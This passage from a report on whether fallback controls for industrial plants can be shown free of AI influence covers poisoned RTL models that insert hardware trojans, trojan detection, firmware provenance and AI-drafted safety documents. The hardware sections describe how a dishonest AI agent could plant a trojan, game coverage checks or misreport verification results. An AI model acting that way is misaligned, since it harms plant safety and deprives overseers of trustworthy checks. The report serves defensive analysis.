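In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) trained models to insert trojans so that they could test a repair method. They point out that chip companies often want to keep their designs off other companies' servers, so they may run a small specialised model trained by an outsider, without being able to check its training data. Playing a malicious outsider, the researchers trained four open models on 10,000 examples of RTL, 8,000 with trojans and 2,000 clean. They then gave each model 100 new prompts meant to bring out the behaviour, and an AI judge decided whether the resulting code contained a trojan.

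| Model | Benchmark score before poisoning | Benchmark score after poisoning | Outputs with a trojan after poisoning | Outputs with a trojan after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 19% | 91% | 16–32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 18% | 94% | 18–20% |
| CodeV-R1 | 57% | 29% | 68% | 16–20% |
| Code Llama 13B | 36% | 21% | 93% | 18–23% |

To repair a suspect model, engineers first train a small, clean teacher model on RTL they trust. They then train the suspect model to imitate the teacher, which they can do without knowing what the trigger is. The ranges in the last column come from teachers of different sizes, and a variant of the method lowered the first model's figure to 9%.

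Even the repaired models would be risky to use for designing a safety system. If a model inserts a trojan in response to 16% of the relevant prompts, and its answers are independent, ten such prompts will produce at least one trojan about 83% of the time. The trojans that survived the repair were mostly ones that change what a circuit does, which is the more dangerous kind for a controller that has to close a valve. Trojans that leak information or slow the chip down were easier to remove.

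However, the attack was crude. Four fifths of the training examples contained trojans, which an attacker could achieve only by controlling the training itself. Someone who slipped a few bad files into a public code collection could poison only a far smaller share. The poisoning also lowered every model's benchmark score by at least 40%, which a careful buyer might notice. But a good score would not prove much, since Knechtel and colleagues cite evidence that most commercial models had already been trained on nearly all the problems in standard benchmarks of this kind.

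Rezakhani and colleagues checked their AI judge against a second one and against their own reading of some of the outputs, and found good agreement. However, they were judging code, and neither their trojans nor those of Sreekumar and colleagues went into a manufactured chip. A real design would go through many more people and tools before manufacture.

AI might also help to find trojans. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model trained on RTL to turn each block of code into a list of numbers, then trained a simpler program to tell clean blocks from altered ones. The method scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. It also picked out the suspicious lines, with a score of up to 0.93.

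These scores are high, but the test was easy. GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans, following instructions for four types, and the detector was trained on the same collection that supplied the test. About 80% of the blocks contained a trojan, so a detector that flagged every block would score about 0.89. In real designs trojans are presumably very rare, and false alarms matter much more. Suppose one block in 10,000 has a trojan and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean blocks. Engineers would have to investigate about 100 false alarms for every real trojan. The results of Sreekumar and colleagues suggest that the detector might also miss the real trojan if it was of an unfamiliar type.

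A detector may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the RTL, and a model that deliberately inserts a trojan might be able to predict what a similar model would check for. Detection tools are probably most useful as a quick first pass, with people reviewing what the tools flag and a sample of what they don't.

### Testing the chip

Engineers test a chip's logic in simulation before manufacture and test the chip itself afterwards. Neither kind of test is likely to set off a well-chosen trigger, for the same reason that random programs would not expose one in a compiler.

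The factory's tests are designed to find broken transistors and wires, not trojans, and software usually generates them from the netlist. If the netlist contains a trojan, the tests will confirm that the factory built it correctly. A trojan added by the factory isn't in the netlist, so the tests aren't designed to exercise it.

Coverage measurement gives engineers a better chance of finding a trojan in the RTL. If a line of code runs only after a rare trigger and the tests never reach it, the coverage report lists it as untested, and an engineer can ask what it is for. Reports on large designs list many untested lines, most of them harmless, such as code for features that this version of the chip will not use. For each line, engineers either write more tests or mark it as an accepted exception.

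The Synopsys agent is meant to take over this tedious work. An honest agent might do it more thoroughly than a tired engineer, and a rise in coverage of the size Synopsys claims would leave fewer places to hide a malicious change. But a dishonest agent could write a test that reaches the suspicious line without setting off the payload, or propose an exception with a plausible reason. The list of exceptions would keep much of its value as a check if it stayed short enough for people to read.

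### Comparing one stage with the next

Like a compiler, synthesis is a natural place to hide a change, because people review the RTL that goes in but rarely look at the netlist that comes out. Chip designers have a good defence that most software developers lack. Equivalence-checking software tries to prove that the RTL and the netlist behave identically. It usually pairs each register (a small store of bits) in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then proves that the logic feeding the two always gives the same result.

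Because this is a proof and not a series of tests, it covers every possible input. Even a trigger too rare for testing to find makes the two descriptions unequal, so the check reports a mismatch. A similar comparison confirms that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist. Design companies routinely run these comparisons to catch ordinary mistakes, and a trojan introduced during synthesis or layout would have to get past them.

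One limit is that the checker is also software. If the same company supplies the synthesis tool and the checker, or one AI agent runs both and reports the results, a single fault could introduce a change and prevent the checker from detecting it. A design team can reduce this risk by running the comparison with another vendor's tool on a computer that the agent cannot access.

Siemens makes a related argument for its own agents, which check each decision against conventional engines (programs that calculate a circuit's properties by fixed methods) so that nobody has to trust the AI alone. This protects against an agent that invents its results or makes a layout that would not work. But the engines check only specified properties, such as whether a circuit is fast enough and whether its layout matches the netlist, and a circuit containing a trojan can pass those checks.

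### Photographing the finished chip

Someone who suspects the factory of altering a chip can open it and compare it with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One group made small changes that stood in for trojans. The other group photographed the chips with a scanning electron microscope and looked for differences, without knowing where the changes were or what they looked like.

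The chips already existed, so the first group altered the layout files instead. This doesn't change the comparison, since the searchers still have to find where the silicon differs from the file. Software lined up the images with the layout and compared the standard gates one by one.

| Chip generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | Found every change |
| 65 nm | Found every change |
| 40 nm | Found every change |
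| 28 nm | Missed three changes |

In total, they found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million gates. That is roughly one in 3,000, few enough for people to check by eye. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust could cover a whole row of gates, and the researchers thought better images would improve the result. The method may do worse on the most advanced processors, which have much smaller features than any of these chips. But the results are encouraging for the many industrial controllers that use older generations of chips.

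Imaging also destroys the chip, so a laboratory cannot photograph the one that goes into the control panel. If a factory changed the masks, every chip made from them would have the trojan, and a single sample could reveal it. If the factory somehow altered only one chip in ten, a laboratory that photographed ten chips would have a 35% chance of picking only clean ones. Imaging looks for visible changes to the layout, so it could miss a change to the dopants unless the laboratory made the extra measurements that Sugawara and colleagues described.

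### When the reference contains the flaw

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of trojans. Their method shows whether the factory made what the design company ordered. If an AI agent had put a trojan in the RTL, synthesis would have turned it into gates, the layout software would have placed them, and the factory would have made them. The photographs would match the layout, so comparing them would not reveal the trojan.

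The same is true of the earlier comparisons, each of which takes the previous stage as its reference. A change is visible only to the check that spans the point where it entered:

| Where the change enters | RTL compared with netlist | Netlist compared with layout | Layout compared with chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Synthesis | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
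| Layout | Not caught | Caught if it alters the circuit | Not caught |
| Masks or fabrication | Not caught | Not caught | Often caught |

The table assumes that the checking tools report accurately. Even so, no check in the top row catches the change, and writing RTL is one of the jobs Cadence advertises for its agent. King's trojan would have passed all three comparisons because it was part of the code that everything else had to match.

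A reference from before the RTL would help where better microscopes would not. The only one is the specification, which mostly lists what a chip must do and seldom rules out everything else it might do. A requirement that the valve close within ten milliseconds of a shutdown signal excludes a trojan that blocks the signal only if someone proves that the RTL meets the requirement in every possible state. If engineers only test it, the trojan's trigger can stay hidden as before.

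Analysts could also try to work out what the circuit does from the photographs, without relying on anyone's layout. Enthusiasts have done this for the 6502, a processor from 1975 with a few thousand transistors. A modern controller chip can have millions. Recovering the netlist from photographs is a large but mostly mechanical job. The analysts would then have to understand a circuit with no comments or meaningful names, and decide which of its rare conditions had a legitimate purpose.

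Reading the RTL is much easier, but only for those who have it. The company that designs a chip can have people review the code, compare it with earlier versions and record which parts an AI agent wrote. A plant that buys a finished controller normally receives none of this. It could pay a laboratory to photograph the chips, but it would need the chip company's layout for comparison. Even if the photographs matched the layout, the plant would still be relying on that company's review of the RTL.

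## AI in firmware and updates, and whether its absence can be shown

A chip's circuit stays the same after it is made, but the supplier of a controller can replace its firmware at any time. A fallback that was AI-free in origin when the plant bought it may therefore no longer be so after an update. The plant would probably not notice, since it normally receives only the binary and a short list of changes. Most firmware developers now seem to use AI somewhere in their work, and it is much easier to show that they used it than that they didn't.

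### From the first version to a late update

Suppose a plant bought a valve controller in 2019, before AI coding assistants were in common use. The supplier's programmers wrote the firmware by hand, tested it on a bench and reviewed each other's changes.

In 2027 the supplier learns of a security hole in the code that handles network messages. A programmer asks an AI assistant for a fix, and it proposes ten lines of code. An AI agent then writes unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, and revises the fix until it compiles and passes them. Another AI reviews the change and finds no problems. A person approves it, partly because the tests passed and the review was clean.

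Two years later the original processor goes out of production, and the supplier has to port the firmware to a new one. That means rewriting the drivers, the code that operates particular pieces of hardware. The work is tedious, and programmers may be glad to hand it to an AI model. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (2026) already tests models on the similar job of adapting Linux drivers after changes to the internal interfaces of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

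AI may also have written part of the firmware even if nobody at the supplier used it. The network code may come from another company or an open-source project, and many embedded devices (those with a computer built in for a particular job) run Linux. Version 5.10 of the Linux kernel came out in December 2020, but it has since received more than 31,000 changes, according to LWN, a news site that follows kernel development. A manufacturer that chose 5.10 for its age and then installed the updates would get a good deal of code from after 2020.

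Even a fix that a person wrote may exist because an AI pointed out the fault. In 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, attributed unusually large batches of late fixes to AI review tools, with people still writing and submitting the patches, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. This mostly benefits anyone who relies on the kernel. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a system that tries to turn an AI reviewer's written bug report into a program that triggers the bug, so that maintainers can check whether it is real. Such a program makes a false report easy to dismiss, but it can't reveal a fault that the AI reviewer noticed and left out.

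### How common AI is in firmware development

Black Duck (2025), which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, commissioned a survey of 785 development and security professionals who work with embedded software. In June 2025, 89.3% said their organisations used AI coding assistants. Respondents could presumably say this even if only a few of their organisation's programmers used one, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of any product's firmware AI wrote.

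A smaller survey covers systems closer to those used in a fallback. RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, questioned more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Chad Cox (2025) reports in *New RunSafe Security Report* that 80.5% were using AI tools in development and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code in production systems. Oddly, more people had deployed such code than were using the tools. Some may have received it from suppliers, stopped using AI since, or read the questions loosely.

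RunSafe's respondents most often named testing and validation as a use for AI (28%), followed by code generation (19%), with deployment and documentation close behind, according to Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*. Nearly half had AI-generated code in several systems, and 96% were confident that their existing tools could find vulnerabilities in it. That confidence may be justified for common mistakes, but tools that look for known kinds of flaw would not necessarily detect a deliberate trigger.

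Both sponsors benefit from a high number, because AI-generated code is a reason to buy their products. People with an interest in AI may also have been more willing to answer. But the figures would have to be badly wrong for AI use to be rare. Even if the true share of firmware developers using AI were about 45%, half of what Black Duck found, a controller with code from three companies that each decided independently would have only about a 17% chance that none of them used AI.

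Black Duck's *AI Coding Hits 97% Enterprise Adoption* (2026) reports a newer survey of more than 800 software engineers and other professionals, but it covers large companies in general and has the same commercial interest behind it. Academic researchers have instead looked for traces of AI in public projects. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) cites estimates that close to 30% of all projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and 76% of new ones had adopted coding agents by early 2026. These figures are lower partly because they cover only agents, and the rate for private firmware might be higher or lower.

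*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) reports interviews with ten senior experts at four companies that make physical equipment, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Sun and Staron chose people who were already involved in AI projects, so the study doesn't measure how common AI is. The energy-control company used custom agents for unit testing, and participants also described using agents to produce compliance documents, which are part of what a safety assessor later relies on. An engineer at the electronics company had found that a model "becomes much better" with access to the compiler, because it can correct its own errors.

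The companies had more trouble keeping records. A firm that supports a product for ten years normally archives the compiler along with the source code so it can rebuild old releases exactly. "We can check in the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM," one engineer told Sun and Staron. An outside vendor often runs the model and can change or withdraw it, and the same prompt may produce different code the next time. Another engineer said his company needed to store prompts and an identifier for each model but had no process for it. A company can still inspect and rebuild the code an AI wrote, but if someone finds a suspicious fault years later, investigators may be unable to rerun the old model on the same task to see whether it repeats the fault.

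### What a supplier's ban is worth

A plant could buy only from suppliers that forbid their programmers to use AI. In the 2025 survey, Black Duck found that 25% of organisations prohibited AI coding assistants, and 75% of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. That is about 19% of all the organisations. The company's summary gives 18%, and its lead researcher said in an interview that developers were using the assistants at about 70% of the organisations with a ban, which would also come to roughly 18% of the total.

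If the 89.3% of organisations that reported AI use include those that ban it, then about 94% of organisations without a ban used AI assistants, compared with 75% of those with one. A ban therefore makes AI use somewhat less likely, but a supplier with a ban is still three times as likely to have AI-assisted programmers as not. The true ratio could be higher, because respondents could report only the use they knew about.

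An AI assistant can be built into the program developers use to write code, and a developer with a deadline can also copy a question into a chatbot on a phone. Someone reading the finished code wouldn't necessarily see a difference. One machinery company in the study by Sun and Staron went further than a written rule and blocked access to outside AI tools. This is better evidence that AI wasn't used than a policy document, but it doesn't stop developers from using a chatbot on their phones, and no ban on a supplier's staff applies to the people who wrote the libraries they download.

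A supplier could make a ban more credible by having a small team write the fallback's firmware on computers with no connection to AI services, and by keeping a record of all the outside code it uses. That would cost more, and probably few customers have asked for it.

### Whether tests can detect AI-written code

If a supplier's assurance is not enough, an auditor might run the source code through a detector. Xu, Liu and colleagues built one in *From Tokens to Files* (2026) by training two versions of a small language model, one on AI-written code and the other on human code. The detector compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each word or symbol in a file. If the AI-trained version assigns the code a much higher probability than the human-trained version does, the code was probably written by AI. Further software combines these comparisons into scores for blocks of lines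 and for the whole file.

The researchers tested the detector on 11,773 files that AI had written or changed and 2,541 that people had written. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the human files, the best version caught about 48% of the AI files, and the strongest competing detector caught 36%.

The detector did much better when an AI had written the whole file. On a score that counts both kinds of mistake, it got 86 out of 100 for files that an AI wrote from a specification, but only 50 for human code in which an AI had filled in passages. Labelling every file as human would have scored about 40. Most firmware updates, such as the ten-line fix in the valve controller, would fall into the lower-scoring group. A short passage gives the detector less evidence, and an AI given the surrounding code tends to copy its style.

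Xu and colleagues call these numbers an upper bound because they used few models and prompts. The detector's false-alarm rate stayed low, at 0.55% to 0.81%, on 19,445 files from projects older than 2022. But it was much less reliable at identifying which parts of a file an AI had written, and wrongly flagged about 17% of the lines in those same files.

These rates are good enough to show that a large project probably contains some AI-written code, but not that it contains none. If people wrote all 500 source files in a piece of firmware, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about five of them, and the chance that it would flag none is under 1%. If AI had worked on ten of the files, the detector would catch about five, miss the other five, and wrongly flag about five human-written files. An auditor would see about ten flagged files instead of five and might conclude that something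 was different, but could not clear the remaining 490.

The plant is in a worse position than the auditor because it usually has only the binary. The detector relies heavily on comments, the notes programmers write for each other, which compilers discard. When the researchers left comments out of the scoring in one version of the detector, it caught 21% of AI files, down from 47%. When they scored only the code itself, it caught 6%.

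AI-written code may also differ little from human code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, described separating the two in real projects as "difficult if not impossible". They instead searched public projects for files whose comments credited an AI tool, and found 19,816. When they compared the AI-written parts with earlier code from the same projects, they found only small differences on more than 50 measures of properties such as complexity and style. The programmers in this sample were willing to credit an AI and may have been more careful than others. Still, the similarity offers some reassurance about ordinary errors, though it makes an auditor's job harder.

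### Open-source projects that ban or label AI code

Open-source projects publish their code and usually the history of every change, so in principle they can offer better evidence of where their code came from than a commercial supplier can. A few of the best-known projects restricted AI contributions early. Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI language tools. The following month, NetBSD, an operating system descended from Unix, adopted a rule that presumes AI-generated code is tainted and requires developers to get written permission before adding any. In 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated content, though developers could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of the contribution.

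Copyright was a major reason for these bans, since nobody can be sure whose code a model was trained on. Rules written to address copyright offer little protection against sabotage. For example, a contribution would still comply with QEMU's rule if an AI overlooked a fault while helping a person debug it. The projects also cannot reliably detect violations.

Bans are unusual. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. 48.8% of the policies required contributors to disclose their use of AI, with some asking for the name of the tool and others for a description of how the contributor had used it. The policies are also new and change often. Of the 92 that had their own file, 84 dated from 2026, and about half of the 92 had already been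 revised.

The Linux kernel project asks contributors to disclose their use of AI. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed instructions for AI-assisted contributions after the kernel's maintainers reached a consensus in 2025. The resulting document lets people use AI but requires a human to review the code and take responsibility for it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. An AI may not add the line that certifies a contribution's origin. Contributors are supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and the model version.

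LWN counted 31 commits (recorded changes) with the tag in version 7.0 of the kernel and thought many contributors were clearly leaving it out. By the first test release of version 7.2, the count had risen to 706, about 5% of all commits. The rise probably reflects both more AI use and more people following the rule, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out that any such count will be too low, partly because the guidelines exempt trivial uses of a tool.

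In July 2026 the maintainers argued about whether to keep the rule in this form. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising and provided little useful information. Layton (2026) proposed deleting a passage that tells contributors to add the tag. Corbet (2026), replying to Brauner on the kernel mailing list, gave the 7.2 figures and said the project should either find a way to enforce the rule or drop it, since "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful."

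Corbet also recalled that the tag named the model so that, if a particular model tended to produce a certain type of security flaw, the maintainers could find the commits it had worked on. He would not guess whether this would ever prove useful. For someone who depends on a fallback, it is the best argument for the longer tag. If investigators discovered that one model had been planting weaknesses, they could search the history for its name and start with a few hundred commits. If the tag said only "LLM", they would have to check every commit with that tag. In both cases, they would still miss the commits without a tag.

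Tags can also disappear after a contributor adds them. At least one kernel maintainer strips them before accepting a patch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that a squash merge, which combines several commits into one, erases the information that identifies AI involvement, and that AI suggestions accepted inside an editor may leave none. Tags are therefore good evidence that someone used AI, but can hardly be used to show that nobody did.

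### How safety standards classify AI tools

Safety engineers have long dealt with tools that they cannot fully trust, and their standards don't require a supplier to avoid such tools. They ask what would happen if the tool made a mistake. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts software tools into three classes:

| Class | What a mistake in the tool could do | Conventional example | Use of AI that would fit |
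|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that reaches the running program, directly or indirectly | A text editor | Formatting meeting notes |
| T2 | Hide a fault in the program, but not create one | A program that measures test coverage | Writing or running tests |
| T3 | Put a fault into the program | A compiler | Writing or porting firmware |

The requirements increase with the class. For a T3 tool, the supplier needs evidence that the tool meets its specification or, failing that, measures to control the faults it might introduce. A compiler has a fairly precise specification, because the rules of the programming language define what each line should do. A coding model has no comparable specification, and its vendor may replace it every few months. Participants in the study by Sun and Staron said they did not know how to certify agents when the models kept changing.

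Aviation has a workable answer in its main software standard, DO-178C, and the accompanying standard for qualifying tools, DO-330. A manufacturer has to qualify a tool only if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody checks its output. If an AI drafts a function and people then review and test the function as fully as if a colleague had written it, the AI needs no qualification.

For tools that need qualification, DO-330 has five levels. The strictest applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the most critical software and could introduce an error there. A tool that could only miss an error usually gets the lightest level, but the requirements rise if the manufacturer uses its results to justify skipping another check. An AI that runs extra tests is therefore a minor concern, but it becomes a more serious one if a manager decides that its tests can replace human review.

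For ordinary errors, it makes sense to distinguish AI that writes code from AI that only tests it. If an AI only tests, a fault must come from another source and the tests must then miss it. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault and the tests miss one fault in ten. If the two errors are independent, one change in 1,000 reaches the plant with a serious fault. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the rate could be closer to one in 100.

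The classes depend on what a tool is for, so they work less well for an AI that might be hostile. A coverage program cannot edit firmware, so it can safely be placed in T2. An AI agent assigned to testing may well have permission to change the code, since agents often test and repair in one loop, and it would then belong in T3. A supplier that wants to keep a testing agent in T2 should give it a read-only copy of the code and have a separate system record the results.

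Even then, a hostile AI tester could approve a fault that another AI had planted, so the two should come from different sources. Neither standard was designed for a tool that behaves well throughout its assessment and badly afterwards.

### What a plant can ask its supplier

Many suppliers can already provide the software bill of materials that CISA's December 2025 guidance tells buyers to request. In Black Duck's 2025 survey, 70.8% of organisations produced one. Buyers evidently have some influence, since more of these organisations did so because customers or partners wanted it (39.4%) than because of industry regulations (31.5%).

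Such a list doesn't normally record who wrote each component or with what tools, but it is a useful starting point. If it includes an open-source network library, the plant can look up that project's AI policy, see when the version came out and search its history for tags. For the supplier's own code, it has to ask. Questions like these would bring out more than the one CISA suggests about AI inside the product:

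- Which AI tools wrote, tested, reviewed or ported any part of this release, and which versions of them?
- Could any AI agent change the code, or only read it?
- Which changes did a person review line by line?
- What do your own suppliers say when you ask them the same questions?

A supplier that answers in detail will probably admit to some use of AI, which is more useful to most plants than a flat denial because it tells them which parts to examine first. A supplier that says it used none might be right, but the plant can't verify this from the binary and should ask what evidence supports the claim.

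The answers apply to one release only. A contract could require the supplier to answer again before each update and to keep the previous version available. The plant could then delay an update while it checks the answers, though any security holes in the old version would stay unpatched.

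## Manuals, procedures and operator training prepared with AI

If staff at a plant distrust its controllers, they can still open and close valves by hand. This fallback may contain no software, but the operators rely on procedures, piping diagrams, alarm limits and training. If an AI helped prepare these, the operators may learn its mistakes.

### How one wrong number spreads

Suppose a distillation column loses its cooling water. Steam keeps boiling the liquid at the bottom, nothing condenses the vapour at the top, and the pressure rises by 0.4 bar a minute. At 7 bar a relief valve opens and sends flammable gas to a flare. To prevent this, an operator has to walk to the steam valve and close it, and the column then takes a while to stop boiling. If all of that takes five minutes, the pressure will rise by another 2 bar in the meantime, so the operator has to start at:

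7 − (0.4 × 5) = 5 bar

An engineer asks an AI to draft the emergency procedure from the plant's design documents. The draft gives the limit as 6 bar, perhaps because that is correct for a similar column. An operator who follows the draft will be only halfway through the five minutes when the relief valve opens.

The error then spreads through ordinary copying. An instrument engineer sets the high-pressure alarm at 6 bar. The training department programs its simulator to pass any trainee who starts closing the steam valve by 6 bar. The written exam also has 6 as the correct answer, so an older operator who writes 5 loses a mark. Somebody prints the 6 bar figure on a card for the control room wall. An auditor compares the procedure, alarm, simulator, exam and card, finds that all five agree, and approves them.

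All five figures come from the same draft, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right. The simulator could still expose the error if it models the column accurately and the exercise runs long enough, because a trainee who waited until 6 bar would see the relief valve open. But if the exercise ends when the trainee closes the steam valve, it will reinforce the wrong number. The damage would be the same whether a hostile AI chose the number deliberately or it was an honest mistake.

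### AI in nuclear safety documents

Some of the best-documented uses of AI in safety paperwork come from the American nuclear industry. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Microsoft drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory. The tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility with a hypothetical reactor.

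The facility's design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a given pressure. In one section, the tool put the limit at 10,500, a figure that none of its source documents supported. The researchers gave the same task to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both gave the correct limit.

The way the tool worked may explain some of its errors. It split the source documents into short passages, searched for the most relevant ones and gave them to the model. When the researchers let it use less relevant passages, the text began to describe features that are common at nuclear facilities but had no clear basis in the documents for this one. The tool also couldn't read tables or images, and many of the source documents listed parameters in tables.

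Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the chapter and found that it gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts, and that it described safety systems belonging to other types of reactor. They still considered it an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would halve the time needed to write the analysis, though nobody timed the work. An expert will quickly spot the error in the reactor's power, but a leak limit of 10,500 looks plausible, and a reviewer would probably have to look it up to know that it was wrong.

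Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a later project that used a tool from the company Everstar to draft a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day. The US Department of Energy (DOE) said this would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer called the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. But the tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges, a kind of confusion that could easily change 5 bar to 6 in the column example.

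Idaho National Laboratory (2026) has also tried language models on documents for existing reactors, including the technical specifications, which set the limits a plant must stay within. The aim was to help prepare licence amendments that would let plants produce more power. None of these projects produced an emergency procedure for a working plant. But procedures take many of their limits from documents like these, so an error that survived review could end up in a procedure.

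Experts reviewed the AI's text in both drafting projects, and the DOE wants AI to write drafts while its experts refine and review them. This could save time but also weaken the check. An engineer who writes down a limit has to find out where it comes from, whereas a reviewer can approve it because it looks reasonable. Sinha Roy and colleagues also note that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents.

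AI may also take over some of the reviewing. The Department of Energy plans to have an AI agent check AI-written documents against guidance from the regulator, the NRC, before anyone submits them. The NRC planned in 2026 to extend its own use of AI to licensing, inspections and the initial checks on applications. If the models miss the same kinds of errors, an error could pass from the author to the regulator without any model flagging it.

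AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely and should have no part in it. A complete ban would also remove some useful checks. According to the DOE, Everstar's tool could identify missing or inconsistent information across its source documents. Such a search might find that the column's design calculation gives 5 bar while the procedure gives 6, and an engineer could then work out which was right.

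### Errors that people keep after the AI has gone

A plant can correct a wrong number in a procedure in an afternoon, but its operators may keep using the one they learned. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied whether people repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

Participants looked at squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, which represented tissue samples, and used the more common colour to decide whether each sample showed an invented disease. Some participants also saw advice from a simulated AI. In the first two experiments, the advice was right for 50 of 60 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

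The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people would follow the bad advice. Those with the AI got an average of 2.2 of the ten samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two online experiments added a second phase in which some people lost the AI's advice or received it for the first time. The table shows how often each group misjudged the 40/60 samples.

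| Participants | Order | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | AI advice, then none | 35% | 18% |
| 99 | No advice in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 98 | AI advice, then none | 37% | 33% |
| 99 | No advice, then AI advice | 7% | 37% |

In the first of these online experiments (the top two rows), people who had lost the AI's advice still made more than three times as many errors as those who had never had it. In the second, they hardly improved. Yet 58% of the AI-assisted group in the first experiment and about 81% of participants in the second had realised that the AI made mistakes. When new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so that neither answer was correct, people who had used the AI were more likely to choose the answer that matched its earlier mistakes.

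The participants could have found the right answer by looking at the sample, but an operator can't tell from a pressure gauge whether the right limit is 5 or 6 bar, so a wrong threshold might be harder to unlearn. But the participants were students and online volunteers doing a short, artificial task with nothing at stake. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last for months, or whether experienced operators would be as easily misled about equipment they know well.

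The same researchers found the effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which tested whether a warning would help. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who were told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the 40/60 samples while using the AI and 7% afterwards. Those who were not told misjudged 29% and 19%. The difference between the groups after they stopped using the AI was not statistically significant, but a general warning did reduce the inherited bias in the second experiment. In the third, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

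Other teams' work offers some support. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which real clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

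Training with AI can also help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with an AI that marks possible growths on the screen later did better on quality measures. The study followed only six doctors. The AI also did not explain anything or teach any rules, so it could not pass on a wrong limit, as an AI tutor teaching operators an emergency procedure could.

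### Skills that fade when an AI does the work

An operator may know the right limit but be out of practice at controlling the column. This can happen even if the AI made no mistakes and did not help prepare the fallback. When the main system works well, operators rarely need to control the column themselves and can lose the skill.

Before an AI system began controlling the butadiene column at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi, operators adjusted its valves nearly 100 times a day. Unless the plant has arranged practice, an operator who joined after the change may never have controlled that column by hand.

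The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for finding growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

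This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres accept more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have spent less time on each, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered an important gap. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck.

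Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* the AI. That is lower than their rate before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel out the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

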